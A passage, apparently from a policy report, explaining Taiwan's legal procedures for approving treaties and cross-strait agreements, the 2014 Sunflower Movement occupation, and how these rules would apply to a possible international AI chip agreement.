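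For now, Reilly recommends that Taiwan sign agreements with one CPTPP member at a time. Britain signed a trade partnership with Taiwan in 2023 and added three agreements in 2025, on digital trade, investment, and energy and net-zero emissions. Reilly sees these as a step toward joining the CPTPP and a model for Japan, Canada and Australia. CPTPP members also agreed in November 2026 to cooperate against economic coercion, which could make them less afraid of Beijing's reaction if they are willing to share the cost.

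## How Taiwanese law decides which agreements need a vote

Taiwan had to complete its domestic legal steps before it could join the WTO or the Pacific tuna commission, and it would have to do the same for an AI agreement. The Legislative Yuan must vote on any international agreement that is titled a treaty or convention, or that contains a clause on ratification or accession. It must also vote on most other agreements that affect the economy, defence or people's rights. The cabinet decides whether doubtful cases need a vote, and legislators have resented this for decades.

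The Conclusion of Treaties Act of 2015 also allows the president to put a treaty into force inside Taiwan once the legislature has approved it, even if the treaty's depositary will not accept Taiwan's documents.

### What the constitution leaves open

Article 38 of Taiwan's constitution gives the president the power to conclude treaties. Article 58 requires the premier and ministers to put treaties to a cabinet meeting before sending them to the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament. Article 63 gives the Legislative Yuan the power to decide on them. The constitution does not define "treaty".

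That gap grew more important as Taiwan lost diplomatic recognition, because governments that do not recognise Taipei usually avoid the word "treaty". According to press reports from 1993, Taiwan had made five treaties and 256 agreements over the previous five years, 168 of them with governments that did not recognise it. If only texts titled "treaty" needed a vote, the cabinet could conduct most foreign relations without parliament.

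The Legislative Yuan had objected to this since 1948, when it resolved that an agreement's title should not decide whether it needed a vote. It repeated the objection in 1990 and 1992. In a later petition, which the Judicial Yuan published with its ruling, legislators wrote that the cabinet had never really complied. By their count, the cabinet had submitted only two agreements for a vote in more than forty years, one on American forces in Taiwan and one on copyright.

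### The 1993 ruling

The dispute reached the constitutional court after semi-official bodies from Taiwan and China met in Singapore in April 1993 and signed four agreements, including one on checking notarised documents and one on tracing registered mail. The cabinet meant to send them to parliament only for its records. Eighty-four legislators, including Han Kuo-yu, who is now the speaker, asked the court to say which agreements needed a vote and who should decide.

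In *J.Y. Interpretation No. 329* (24 December 1993), the court, part of the judicial branch known as the Judicial Yuan, defined treaties mainly by their content. A text is a treaty in the constitutional sense if it is titled a treaty, or if it has legal effect and directly involves people's rights and duties or important national matters such as defence, diplomacy, finance and the economy. Authorised institutions can sign in place of the governments, so agreements between unofficial offices can count as treaties.

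Texts with the title "treaty" or "convention", or with a ratification clause, must always go to the legislature. Others must go too unless one of three exemptions applies:

- a statute authorised the agreement;
- the legislature approved it in advance;
- its contents match existing domestic law.

The court added that treaties have the same status as statutes. It did not say who decides whether an exemption applies. It also declined to rule on agreements with Beijing, the issue that had prompted the petition.

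Four of the fifteen justices dissented. Chang Teh-sheng thought that every agreement binding under international law should go to parliament. He objected to the exemption for texts that match domestic law, because a government can change its own statutes but cannot freely change what it has promised abroad. For looser arrangements, he wanted the cabinet and parliament to negotiate a practice, since review often caused unforeseen trouble with governments that did not recognise Taiwan.

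Lee Chih-peng argued that legislators could not properly approve a treaty before its contents were settled, and that only the president could authorise someone to sign one. In his view, an agreement signed by an unofficial office with only a ministry's authority would have been void. Lee Chung-sheng considered the matter political and pointed out that the court had refused a month earlier to define the country's territory because that question was political. Yang Yu-ling would have dismissed the petition on procedural grounds, because the full legislature had never debated it.

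### What the 2015 act requires

Taiwan's foreign ministry spent more than twenty years seeking a statute to replace its own treaty regulations, according to the legal scholar Chen-Yu Wang. That statute, the Conclusion of Treaties Act, took effect on 1 July 2015. It applies to agreements that a central government agency, or a body it authorises, makes with a foreign government, a body that a foreign government authorises, or an international organisation.

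Under Article 3, an international written agreement is a treaty if it meets any one of five conditions:

- it has the title of treaty or convention;
- it has a clause on ratification, acceptance, approval or accession;
- it concerns people's rights and duties;
- it concerns important national matters such as defence, diplomacy, public finance or economic interests;
- it differs from domestic law or would require a change to it.

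Any other binding international text is an "agreement". The act's definition of a treaty is wider than the court's, because it drops the word "directly" and adds the condition about domestic law. Read literally, it covers almost any important text. But Article 18 gives the power to decide doubtful cases to the foreign ministry, the justice ministry and the agency in charge of the text, all of which answer to the premier. In 1993 the legislators had wanted that power for themselves.

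Parliament's formal role during negotiations is small. Under Article 6, the agency in charge "may" brief legislators on its aims and on likely points of dispute before the two sides settle a draft. The KMT repeatedly invoked the act to demand details of the tariff talks with Washington, Focus Taiwan reported, but Article 6 gives legislators no clear right to those details. The cabinet normally has to approve the draft before anyone signs it.

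After signing a treaty, the agency has 30 days to report it to the cabinet, which passes it to the Legislative Yuan. The act sets no deadline for the cabinet to do so. The ART, the 2026 trade agreement with the United States, had to wait while the premier sought word from Washington on its status, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026). The act also sets no deadline for the legislature to vote. If a treaty involves state secrets, national security or diplomatic concerns, legislators must consider it in closed session.

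Article 8 keeps the court's three exemptions, but they do not apply to any text with a treaty title or a ratification or accession clause. The president promulgates an exempt treaty once it is in force, and the legislature receives it for reference. The legislature also receives ordinary agreements for reference after they take effect. But under Article 12, the cabinet can withhold an ordinary agreement from the legislature if it contains state secrets, or if diplomatic concerns are serious enough to affect national security or interests. Whether a secret agreement on chips is classed as a treaty or an ordinary agreement could therefore decide whether the legislature sees it.

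Legislators have different powers over two-party and multilateral treaties. If they amend a two-party treaty, the agency must take it back and renegotiate. They cannot amend a multilateral treaty, but unless the treaty forbids it, they can propose reservations, which are statements that Taiwan does not accept particular provisions. If they reject either kind of treaty, the agency must notify the other side immediately. The drafters of a multilateral AI treaty could limit Taiwan's legislators to a yes-or-no vote by banning reservations. That would protect the rules, but legislators who disliked one clause could object only by rejecting the whole treaty.

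### When the depositary refuses the document

Under Article 11, after the legislature approves a treaty that has a ratification or accession clause, the president issues the formal document, and the government exchanges it with the other side or sends it to the depositary. The president promulgates the treaty once the exchange or deposit has taken effect. If "special circumstances" make exchange or deposit impossible, the president promulgates the treaty directly.

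Taiwan needed separate acts to give domestic force to the human rights treaties that the UN would not let it join. Under Article 11, a treaty has the force of domestic law from the effective date that the president announces, whether or not anyone abroad has accepted Taiwan's ratification papers. One vote and one presidential order could therefore be enough to give domestic force to an AI treaty that Taiwan could not formally join.

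The 2015 act leaves practical problems. Many treaty provisions place duties on governments, as "States Parties", and may not bind companies directly, so a court might hesitate to fine TSMC under one. An implementing act can fill in the details and set a timetable. Taiwan's act on the UN anti-corruption convention, published by the Ministry of Justice, gives agencies three years to fix conflicting laws and measures, while the 2015 act sets no such deadline.

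A treaty's rank in Taiwanese law is also uncertain. The 1993 majority gave treaties the same rank as statutes, so legislators might be able to override an AI treaty with a later law. Lee Chih-peng disagreed. He read Article 141 of the constitution, which requires respect for treaties, as giving them priority.

Updates could cause trouble more often, because Article 16 applies the rules for concluding a treaty to amending, suspending or leaving it. If an AI treaty's members lowered the limit on chip performance every year, Taiwan might need a vote each time, on changes it had no say in. A statute could avoid this by authorising a ministry to adopt new limits by regulation, as the environment ministry already does for ozone-depleting chemicals. Article 16 also means that a cabinet would need to go back to parliament to leave the treaty, which should reassure Taiwan's partners.

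### From committee to promulgation

A 2010 agreement with Vietnam shows how review works, although it predates the act. The two sides' unofficial offices signed it on 14 April, and the cabinet sent it to the Legislative Yuan for a vote.

Such an item first goes on the agenda of the plenary, the meeting of all members, which refers it to committee. The parties often agree on the referral beforehand. In February 2026 they settled the date and the committees for a bill on defence purchases, according to Focus Taiwan's *Political parties agree to send special defense bill to committee* (2026). A broad agreement may go to several committees at once. The Taipei Times reported that the ART was due to go to a joint session of the foreign affairs and defence, finance, and economics committees.

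The Vietnam agreement went to the foreign affairs committee, where a judge from the Judicial Yuan criticised several provisions, a rare case of an official opposing a cabinet proposal. Because of fears that the agreement favoured Vietnam, the committee attached a resolution telling the foreign ministry to negotiate with Hanoi if problems arose, the Taipei Times reported that May. The resolution did not change the text, so nobody had to reopen the talks. Sources expected the KMT and TPP to approve the ART in much the same way, with nonbinding resolutions, according to the Taipei Times' *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12* (2026).

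If the parties still disagree after the committee stage, the speaker calls their leaders together for cross-party negotiation. These talks can settle the wording of resolutions or the timing of a vote. If they produce no deal within a month, the plenary can take up the matter. A treaty needs two readings, one fewer than a bill, and passes by a majority of the members present.

The cabinet can still object by returning, within ten days, a decision it considers hard to carry out. The legislature then has 15 days to respond. If more than half of all members uphold the original decision, the cabinet must accept it, as the Taipei Times explained during a dispute over other legislation in 2024. The KMT and TPP together have enough votes to uphold a decision.

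Promulgation normally requires the signatures of the president and the premier. The presidential gazette of 25 January 2017 contains an order, signed by both, promulgating a tax agreement between Taiwan's office in Poland and Poland's office in Taipei. The order gave the agreement's effective date as 30 December 2016, almost four weeks before the gazette's date. An agreement between two unofficial offices can therefore go through the same final step as a treaty between states.

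The premier's signature on new laws was a formality until December 2025, when Cho Jung-tai became the first premier to block a law by refusing to sign it. By August 2026 he had refused seven times, according to the Taipei Times. His cabinet says the constitution requires him to act to "uphold the constitutional order". The opposition replies that the signature exists to check the president, and that a premier who dislikes a law should ask for another vote. An American scholar called the tactic "blatantly unconstitutional", according to Focus Taiwan's *Premier defends use of countersignature as U.S. scholar raises concerns* (2026).

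A premier has little reason to block a treaty that his own cabinet negotiated. He might if legislators attached a reservation he could not accept, or if they rewrote the law needed to carry out the treaty.

### Why agreements with Beijing are separate

The 2015 act covers agreements with foreign governments and international organisations. Taiwanese law does not treat the PRC as a foreign government, because the constitution dates from when the ROC governed the mainland. In 1993 the court said that agreements between the two sides were not "international written agreements" in the sense of its ruling, and the act's drafters took the same approach. A different law governs those agreements, and gaps in it helped cause the 2014 occupation of parliament.

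In 2019, some civic groups proposed ending the separation by adding rules to the treaty act for deals with Beijing, the Taipei Times reported. The rules would have required any such deal to treat Taiwan as a sovereign state, and the government to get parliament's approval before negotiating.

An AI treaty with many members would probably follow the ordinary route even if the PRC also belonged. The legislature approved Taiwan's entry into the WTO in 2001, when the PRC was also joining, and accepted a WTO protocol on customs procedures in 2015, as Focus Taiwan reported. But a separate deal between Taipei and Beijing on inspecting chip factories would fall outside the act.

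### Four ways to commit Taiwan

Taiwan's government could take on the duties of an AI agreement in several legal forms, and the form it chooses determines whether a vote is needed.

| Form | Vote needed? | Where the law is unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration that Taiwan will follow a treaty's rules | Probably not | When a declaration amounts to accession |
| Agreement signed through AIT and TECRO | Yes, if it restricts chips or admits inspectors, unless exempt | How closely it must match existing law to be exempt |
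| Technical memorandum | Only if it is binding and meets one of the act's conditions for a treaty | What counts as purely technical |
| Change to a regulation | No, if a statute already permits it | How far the statute reaches |

A declaration by Taipei alone has no other party, so it is hard to call it an international agreement. The cabinet could probably issue one quickly, without a vote. But the declaration would not bind TSMC, because Taiwanese law requires a statute for matters that affect people's rights and duties. If Taipei used the treaty's accession clause instead, it would need a vote, even if it knew that the depositary would refuse the document. The act does not mention declarations, so it is unclear whether a formal written promise to be bound, addressed to the treaty's members, would need a vote.

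The act clearly covers AIT and TECRO, since both act with their governments' authority. Disputes are usually over how to classify an agreement. In 2023 the cabinet described a trade agreement signed by Taiwan's representative in Washington and an AIT official as an "executive agreement". An alliance of civic groups said this broke the 2015 act, the Taipei Times reported, and the KMT demanded a review. By January 2026 the cabinet said that any reciprocal trade deal with Washington needed the legislature's approval, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal requires legislative approval* (2026).

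An agreement to inspect chip factories would affect both the economy and a company's rights, so it would count as a treaty. It could avoid a vote only if it had no ratification clause and met one of the three exemptions. The most useful exemption would be advance approval, where the legislature authorises talks within fixed limits and the cabinet can then sign without returning for a vote. Chang warned in 1993 that the final text might not match what the legislature had approved.

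Memoranda vary more. A binding memorandum that only sets the format of production records would go to parliament for reference, while a non-binding one would fall outside the act. A memorandum that made TSMC hand those records to foreign inspectors would need a vote because it would concern rights and duties. Under Article 14, annexes and agreed minutes go to parliament with their treaty, which makes it harder to move difficult provisions into a side document. *Taiwan and U.S. sign pivotal trade agreement Feb. 13* (Liu, Pan Yuan and Yu, 2026) reports that the cabinet also said it would submit a memorandum signed with the United States in January 2026 for review alongside the ART.

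Changing a regulation is the fastest option, but a ministry can do it only if an existing statute gives it the power. The ministry must still send the regulation to the legislature, and the legislators who petitioned the court in 1993 noted that members could then subject it to a full review. If foreign governments wanted chip limits that went beyond the statute, the cabinet would have to ask the legislature to amend it.

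## The service trade agreement with China and the 2014 occupation of the legislature

Taiwan has a separate law for agreements with Beijing, and the best-known attempt to use it failed. In June 2013 negotiators signed the Cross-Strait Service Trade Agreement (CSSTA), which would have opened dozens of service industries on each side to companies from the other. The KMT held the presidency and a majority in the legislature, so the pact seemed likely to pass. In March 2014 students and other protesters began a 23-day occupation of the legislature to stop it, known as the Sunflower Movement, and the legislature never approved the pact.

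The protesters also wanted a law giving parliament more control over all future agreements with Beijing. Legislators never passed one, but in 2019 they added a narrower rule, Article 5-3, which covers only "political" agreements and sets thresholds that almost no agreement could meet. The rule defines "political" so loosely that it is unclear whether an AI agreement with Beijing would have to meet those thresholds.

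### What the pact would have done

Taipei and Beijing do not recognise each other, so they sign agreements through two semi-official bodies, Taiwan's Straits Exchange Foundation and the PRC's Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits. On 29 June 2010 the two bodies signed the Economic Cooperation Framework Agreement (ECFA) in Chongqing. It cut tariffs on a first list of goods and committed both sides to negotiate further agreements, including one on services. The Legislative Yuan approved the ECFA that August.

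Lin Join-sane, head of Taiwan's Straits Exchange Foundation, and Chen Deming, head of the PRC's Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits, signed the Cross-Strait Service Trade Agreement (CSSTA) in Shanghai on 21 June 2013. The PRC promised to open 80 categories of services to Taiwanese firms, and Taiwan promised to open 64 to firms from the PRC. The categories included banking, health care, tourism, telecommunications, printing and hairdressing.

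The Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, which studied the pact for Taiwan's economics ministry, estimated that it would raise Taiwan's GDP by only 0.025% to 0.034%. The study came out in July 2013, after the signing, so legislators and the affected industries could not use it to influence the talks.

President Ma Ying-jeou's government therefore defended the pact largely by pointing to what it might lead to. Other governments hesitated to sign trade agreements with Taiwan for fear of Beijing's reaction, and Ma argued that good economic relations with Beijing would make them less afraid. There was some evidence for this, since Taiwan signed trade agreements with New Zealand in July 2013 and Singapore that November, although neither country recognises it. Supporters also expected more investment from the PRC and warned that rejecting a signed agreement would make Taiwan look like an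 unreliable partner.

Opponents first complained about secrecy, since most legislators and business owners learned the details only after the signing. Rex How, a publisher who advised Ma, warned publicly just before the signing that the pact would hurt Taiwan's small publishers and printers, and later resigned as an adviser. Jang Show-ling, an economist at National Taiwan University, argued that the exchange was lopsided. Taiwan's service firms were mostly small, while their new competitors could be large companies with state backing. Some of the PRC's concessions also applied only in certain provinces, whereas Taiwan's applied to the whole island.

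Critics also objected on security grounds. They feared that PRC investors could gain influence over telecommunications and publishing, and that Beijing could put pressure on Taiwan if its economy depended more heavily on the mainland. Beijing later used the framework agreement to apply such pressure. In 2024, while relations with the DPP government were poor, it suspended the agreement's tariff cuts on 146 Taiwanese products in two rounds. The suspensions show that Beijing was willing to withdraw trade benefits for political reasons, though they do not prove that opening sectors such as hairdressing would have endangered Taiwan.

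### Review or filing for reference

Taiwan's law on relations with the mainland, usually called the cross-strait act, sets the procedure. It defines the mainland as the territory of the Republic of China outside Taiwan and the smaller islands that Taipei governs. *Act Governing Relations Between Peoples of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland* (2003), an English text of an earlier version, says the law regulates dealings between the two peoples "before national unification".

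Article 5 requires the cabinet to approve a draft before anyone signs it. The agency in charge must report the agreement to the cabinet within 30 days of the signing. If the agreement requires a change in the law, or deals with something that only a statute can regulate, the cabinet must send it to the Legislative Yuan for review, which means a vote. Otherwise the cabinet itself approves the agreement and sends it to the legislature for reference, in confidence if necessary.

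The cabinet sent the CSSTA to the legislature for reference because, it said, the agreement required no change in the law. This was a reasonable argument, since Article 73 of the same act lets PRC investors into Taiwan with official permission and lets ministries decide by regulation which industries they may enter and how large a stake they may hold. Ministries could therefore have opened many of the 64 categories themselves. Opponents answered that the legislature should consider an agreement affecting so many livelihoods even if ministries had the power to carry it out. The constitutional court could have settled the matter in 1993 but declined to rule on agreements with Beijing.

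In June 2013 the KMT and the opposition made a political deal that the legislature would review the pact item by item, which went further than Article 5 required. Speaker Wang Jin-pyng, a KMT member, confirmed on 26 June that each item would get a separate vote, the Taipei Times reported. A day earlier the Mainland Affairs Council, the cabinet agency that handles relations with Beijing, had told legislators that they could accept or reject the pact but not alter it. Its spokeswoman said this only described how legislatures had handled similar agreements. The council's minister had said the government would "respect" the legislature's decision.

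The distinction mattered because changing a single item would have sent Taiwan's negotiators back to Beijing. Legislators who liked most of the pact but wanted to protect printers, for example, could have reopened the whole agreement. With a single vote on everything, they would have had to accept the printing clause or lose the banking one.

The KMT later relied on another rule, Article 61 of the law on the legislature's powers. When the government files a regulation or other executive order and enough members object, the order goes to a committee. The committee has three months to review it, which can be extended once. If it does not finish in time, the law treats the order as reviewed, so that a committee cannot hold up routine regulations indefinitely by doing nothing.

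The KMT argued that the rule applied because the cabinet had filed the CSSTA for reference, so the review would end automatically after three months and the opposition could not block the pact by delaying it. The opposition replied that the pact was not an executive order and that the parties had promised a real review. If the opposition was right, a minority able to paralyse the committee could hold up the pact indefinitely.

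### The occupation

In September 2013 the parties agreed to hold 16 public hearings, with the KMT and the DPP chairing eight each. The KMT finished its eight within a week. Some campaign groups and affected businesses were invited at the last minute or not at all. Chang Ching-chung, the KMT legislator who presided, told attendees that the legislature had to adopt the agreement whole and could not amend it. The DPP had still not finished its hearings by March 2014.

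On 17 March 2014, DPP members blocked the podium to stop Chang from opening the committee's review. He took out a small microphone and, in about 30 seconds, declared that the three months had run out, the review was over and the pact would go to the full legislature. The KMT planned a final vote for 21 March.

At about nine the next evening protesters climbed the fence and broke into the building. Around 300 of them held the debating chamber overnight despite several police attempts to remove them. Their best-known leaders were two students, Lin Fei-fan and Chen Wei-ting, and the legal scholar Huang Kuo-chang. A florist sent the protesters a thousand sunflowers, which gave the movement its name.

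Premier Jiang Yi-huah wanted riot police to clear the chamber, but Speaker Wang promised on 20 March not to use force. Wang also refused to meet Ma and Jiang to discuss a joint response. He had a quarrel with Ma, who had tried to have him expelled from the KMT six months earlier. Because Wang would not use force, the protesters could stay, and there was no vote on 21 March.

At first the protesters asked only for the item-by-item review that the parties had promised. They later demanded that the legislature reject the pact, pass an oversight law for all agreements with Beijing, and hold a citizens' conference on the constitution. Jiang met demonstrators outside the building on 22 March but refused to withdraw the pact. Ma also refused at a press conference the next day, and denied acting on Beijing's orders.

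That evening another group broke into the cabinet's headquarters nearby, and this time the government used force. About a thousand police officers used batons and water cannon to clear the building and its grounds, finishing by five in the morning. More than 150 people were injured, and police arrested 61. A journalists' association counted over ten attacks on reporters.

Attempts to compromise failed. The KMT offered a line-by-line review by the full legislature but refused to send the pact back to committee. When it later offered a joint committee review, the DPP insisted on a body to examine all agreements with Beijing. Ma invited student representatives to talks on 25 March. They declined the next day because they thought he would keep controlling KMT legislators through party discipline whatever he told them. That day they also asked every legislator to sign a pledge to pass an oversight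 law before voting on the pact.

On 30 March a crowd filled the avenue in front of the Presidential Office. The organisers counted about 500,000 people and the police 116,000. Two days later Chang An-lo, a former gang leader who favours unification with the PRC, led hundreds of supporters of the pact in a march on the legislature.

Speaker Wang ended the impasse on 6 April, when he visited the chamber and promised to postpone the pact until the legislature had passed an oversight law. He had not told Ma beforehand. A KMT caucus official complained that Wang had not informed the party, and Jiang called the concession unrealistic. The protesters announced the next day that they would leave, and they cleaned the chamber before leaving on 10 April.

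### Public opinion and the courts

Polls suggest that the protesters' complaint about procedure was more popular than their methods. In the first days of the occupation, the broadcaster TVBS found that 48% of respondents supported it and 40% opposed it. About 70% wanted an item-by-item review of the agreement. TVBS later found that 58% disapproved of the break-in at the cabinet building.

Ma and his supporters considered the occupation undemocratic. Voters had re-elected him in 2012 with 51.6% of the vote and given the KMT 64 of the legislature's 113 seats. A few hundred people had then broken in and prevented that majority from voting. DPP legislators had also obstructed the committee and left their own hearings unfinished, so the KMT could not have just waited for them. Accepting the occupation would also justify occupying parliament to force an agreement through.

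The protesters' defenders replied that the KMT had broken its own promise first. It had agreed to an item-by-item review, which Chang replaced with a half-minute announcement. The KMT had been elected with enough seats to win votes, they argued, but it still had to hold the debate it had promised. The occupiers had no power to reject the pact themselves. The KMT kept its majority for almost two years after they left but never put the pact to a final vote.

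This last point weakens the claim that the occupation permanently took the decision away from elected politicians. The occupation did impose a condition that they had not voted for and were afraid to defy. Whether that was legitimate depends mostly on how seriously one takes the broken promise.

The courts treated the two break-ins differently. In March 2017 the Taipei District Court acquitted Huang, Lin, Chen and their co-defendants over the occupation of the legislature, accepting that it was civil disobedience. The High Court upheld the acquittals a year later. In April 2020 the High Court convicted seven protesters over the break-in at the cabinet building. The Supreme Court then found that their actions went beyond civil disobedience, but it threw out the convictions for incitement and sent the case back. The case ended there because the cabinet had withdrawn most of its complaints.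 Courts also convicted 11 other protesters of damaging property or obstructing officers.

In August 2015 the Taipei District Court found that officers had broken the law on the use of police weapons during the eviction, and ordered the city government to compensate an injured protester.

### Why the legislature passed neither the pact nor an oversight law

The KMT lost heavily in the local elections of November 2014, and in January 2016 it lost the presidency and, for the first time, its legislative majority. The protest contributed to these losses, but so did anger over food safety scandals and the economy. The new government of Tsai Ing-wen did not want to revive the CSSTA, and Beijing cut off official contact with it within months. The two sides never finished a planned companion agreement on trade in goods.

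All sides supported the oversight law in principle, but the rival drafts differed on how much power to give the legislature and how to describe the PRC.

Ma's cabinet approved its draft bill in April 2014. Under it, officials would have briefed legislators and the public at several stages of a negotiation and checked each agreement for risks to national security, but the cabinet would still have decided whether to negotiate. Ma wanted the legislature to consider the bill and the CSSTA at the same time, while the protesters wanted the law passed first so that it would apply to the pact.

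The draft from civic groups was much stricter. The government would have needed the legislature's permission to open talks, and legislators could have changed the resulting agreement. The draft also treated an agreement with Beijing as one between the governments of two separate states. The KMT objected that this contradicted the constitution, under which the mainland is still ROC territory.

The DPP proposed another draft in 2016, after winning its majority. The draft used the neutral phrase "the two sides of the strait" and did not require legislators to approve a negotiation in advance. Civic groups that had worked with the DPP in 2014 accused it of settling for much less than the protesters had demanded. The party had the votes to pass the draft throughout the next eight years but never passed it.

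It was cautious because the law would have had nothing to regulate while no talks were under way, and would have caused a dispute however it described the PRC. Beijing would have treated calling the PRC a foreign state as a step towards formal independence, and many DPP supporters would have objected if the law did not do so.

Bills lapse when a legislature's term ends, so members would have to introduce any of these drafts again. A cabinet that wanted the CSSTA approved would probably have to resubmit it too. In 2023, while running for president, TPP founder Ko Wen-je suggested reopening talks on the pact. Huang Kuo-chang, who had helped lead the occupation against the pact, joined the TPP later that year and became its chairman in 2025.

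By August 2026 Taiwan still had no general oversight law, and Article 5 still had the two routes that had caused the trouble. Lai Chung-chiang, who leads the campaign group Economic Democracy Union, warned in 2019 that the act was vague enough to allow a repeat of 2014. "Only this time, what could be sold are Taiwan's sovereignty and democracy," he said at a news conference outside the legislature, the Taipei Times reported.

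### The 2019 rule for political agreements

Lai was reacting to the KMT's chairman, Wu Den-yih, who had suggested in February 2019 that his party could sign a peace treaty with Beijing if it won the next election. Wu said it would do so under the cross-strait act. According to the Taipei Times, Chen Ming-tong, the minister in charge of the Mainland Affairs Council, called Wu the main reason for a new bill. CNA's *Taiwan passes bill for referendum on cross-strait agreements* (2019) reports that the cabinet's spokeswoman also pointed to a 2 January speech by the PRC's leader, Xi Jinping. Xi had proposed that Taiwan unify with the PRC under "one country, two systems", the formula Beijing uses for Hong Kong, and that representatives of Taiwanese society discuss it with Beijing.

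The DPP had earlier favoured a proposal to put agreements with Beijing to a referendum that would require approval from more than half of all eligible voters. Once in office, its government opposed the idea because it would intrude on the president's power to conduct political talks, according to the Taipei Times' *Legislative body agrees on vital parts of referendum bill*. The 2019 bill, which the legislature passed on 31 May, restored that threshold, but only for political agreements.

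Article 5-3 works in this order:

1. At least 90 days before talks begin, the cabinet sends the legislature a plan for the agreement and an assessment of its constitutional and political impact.
2. The legislature votes on whether the talks may begin.
3. Negotiators follow the plan and report back. The legislature can order them to stop if it decides that the talks can no longer follow the plan, and the cabinet must stop them if it reaches the same conclusion.
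4. When the draft is ready, the cabinet and then the president approve it. The cabinet publishes the full text and sends it to the legislature, which holds hearings and votes again.
5. If the draft passes, it goes to a national referendum. Only after a yes vote can anyone sign it.

Both votes in the legislature need three-quarters of all members to attend and three-quarters of those present to agree. For the referendum, the base is the whole electorate, including people who stay at home. The election commission put that at 20,007,484 people for the referendum of 28 November 2026 on nuclear power, according to the Strait Herald's *More Than 19.57 Million Eligible to Vote in Taiwan's Year-End Elections* (2026). The thresholds then come out as follows:

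| Decision | Rule | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start talks | Three-quarters attend, three-quarters of those agree | 64 votes if 85 members attend, 85 if all 113 do |
| Order talks to stop | Half of all members | 57 votes |
| Approve the draft | Same as for starting talks | 64 to 85 votes |
| Pass the referendum | More than half of all eligible voters | 10,003,743 yes votes |

Any 29 members can therefore block a political agreement, either by voting no or by staying away so that too few attend. The DPP and the KMT each have more than 29 members, so an agreement would need support from both parties.

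The referendum would be harder still. If 70% of the electorate voted, more than 71% of them would have to vote yes. At 60% turnout, the figure rises to 83%, so opponents could help defeat an agreement by not voting. No candidate in Taiwan has ever won ten million votes; the record is Tsai's 8.17 million in 2020.

These are almost the same thresholds as for amending the constitution. In March 2022 the legislature voted 109 to 0 for an amendment to lower the voting age from 20 to 18. In the referendum that November, 5.65 million people voted for it and 5.02 million against, but it failed because it needed about 9.6 million yes votes. An agreement with Beijing would almost certainly face much stronger opposition.

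Taiwan News noted the comparison with a constitutional amendment when the cabinet approved the bill. Eric Chu, a KMT politician then seeking the party's presidential nomination, said the bill would block peace. Some legal scholars thought an ordinary law could not add conditions on agreements beyond those in the constitution. Others considered the bill unnecessary, because an agreement that changed the country's territory or system of government would need a constitutional amendment anyway.

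Wen-Tsong Chiou (2019), a legal scholar at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, discusses these objections in *Is It Wrong to Hold Political Agreements with China to the Standard of a Constitutional Amendment?* He points out that other democracies also require more than an ordinary vote to give up sovereign powers. Denmark requires five-sixths of its parliament, or an ordinary majority followed by a referendum. Finland requires two-thirds of its parliament. He answers the charge that the bill would block peace by arguing that Taiwan should welcome a rule that blocked a surrender presented as peace.

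The comparison supports a high threshold, but Taiwan's requirements are stricter than either of the others. Denmark requires either a large majority in parliament or a referendum, whereas Taiwan requires both. Taiwan also requires the first vote before negotiators can find out what Beijing would offer.

Even an agreement that met every threshold could not give up Taiwan's status as a sovereign state or its free and democratic constitutional order. Article 5-3 bars both subjects from political talks and voids any negotiation or agreement that breaks its rules.

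### Whether an AI agreement with Beijing would count as political

If Taipei and Beijing agreed to limit the production of AI chips and to let each other's inspectors count them, the cross-strait act would apply. Article 4-2 covers any document the two sides sign that involves the exercise of public authority or political issues, and it treats annexes and agreed minutes as part of the agreement. TSMC could not avoid the act by making its own arrangement with a PRC agency, because Article 5-1 forbids companies to sign such documents without official authorisation. Inspectors from the PRC would need a permit under Article 10 to enter Taiwan.

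It is much less clear whether Article 5-3 would apply. The act defines a political agreement as one with "constitutional or major political" impact, but it includes no examples and does not specify who decides whether an agreement qualifies. In practice the cabinet would decide first, since it has to submit the plan. It would have a strong reason to call the agreement economic or technical to avoid the thresholds. But if a court later disagreed, the agreement would be void, and the talks that produced it might be too.

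The cabinet could cite Chen's assurance in February 2019 that economic agreements would not have to meet the stricter standards. On that view, Article 5-3 would not have applied even to the CSSTA, which caused the worst political crisis of Ma's presidency. In *Mega-Constitutional Referendums and Taiwan's Future*, Yen-Tu Su (2022), also a legal scholar at Academia Sinica, gives some support to a narrow reading of Article 5-3. He groups the Article 5-3 vote with the referendums on amending the constitution and changing the national territory, because all concern major changes to sovereignty or the constitutional order. A limit on chip production would not normally be such a change.

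Opponents would have a good answer, because the cabinet's draft was aimed, according to Chiou, at measures to build military trust as well as at peace accords and formal ends to hostilities. Letting rivals inspect each other's production of a technology with military uses is very similar to such a measure. Many people in Taiwan also believe that the world's dependence on the island's chip factories helps to deter an attack, so they would see a PRC inspector inside one of those factories as a matter of national survival.

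Whether the agreement counts as political probably depends on what it does. An exchange of production figures looks technical, and Article 4-2 even lets the ministry concerned take charge of specialised agreements if the cabinet consents. A right for Beijing to enter Taiwan's factories or veto their output would be much harder to call technical. The wording could matter as much as the duties. Beijing wanted Taipei to accept the one-China principle before it would discuss including Taiwan in the chemical weapons treaty. If it made the same demand here, the agreement would clearly be political, and a clause that gave up Taiwan's statehood would make it void.

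An agreement outside Article 5-3 would fall under Article 5. Rules that restricted TSMC's business would need a statute, which the legislature would have to pass by an ordinary majority. A purely technical agreement could go to the legislature for reference, perhaps in confidence. That would be lawful, but the cabinet took the same route with the CSSTA, and a secret agreement with Beijing about chips would be a far more obvious target for protest than one about hairdressing and printing services.

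Taipei could avoid most of these problems by signing nothing with Beijing. If it accepted inspections through an agreement with the United States or an international agency, as it does for its nuclear sites, the ordinary rules for treaties would apply. Inspectors from outside the PRC could report to every member of the AI agreement, including the PRC. Beijing would have to trust their reports, as it has had to trust reports on Taiwan's reactors since 1971.

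## Trade agreements with the United States in 2023 and 2026

Agreements with the United States fall under Taiwan's ordinary treaty rules, and the Legislative Yuan can approve them quickly. It passed a trade agreement in July 2023, less than two months after the signing. AIT and TECRO, the two sides' unofficial offices, signed the much larger Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) on 12 February 2026, but by 26 November the cabinet had still not sent it to the legislature.

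The KMT and TPP, which have held a joint majority since 2024, object to parts of the ART but have had no chance to vote on it. The cabinet is withholding it from the legislature because the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs the agreement was meant to lower, and Washington has not settled what will replace them.

### A small agreement, quickly approved

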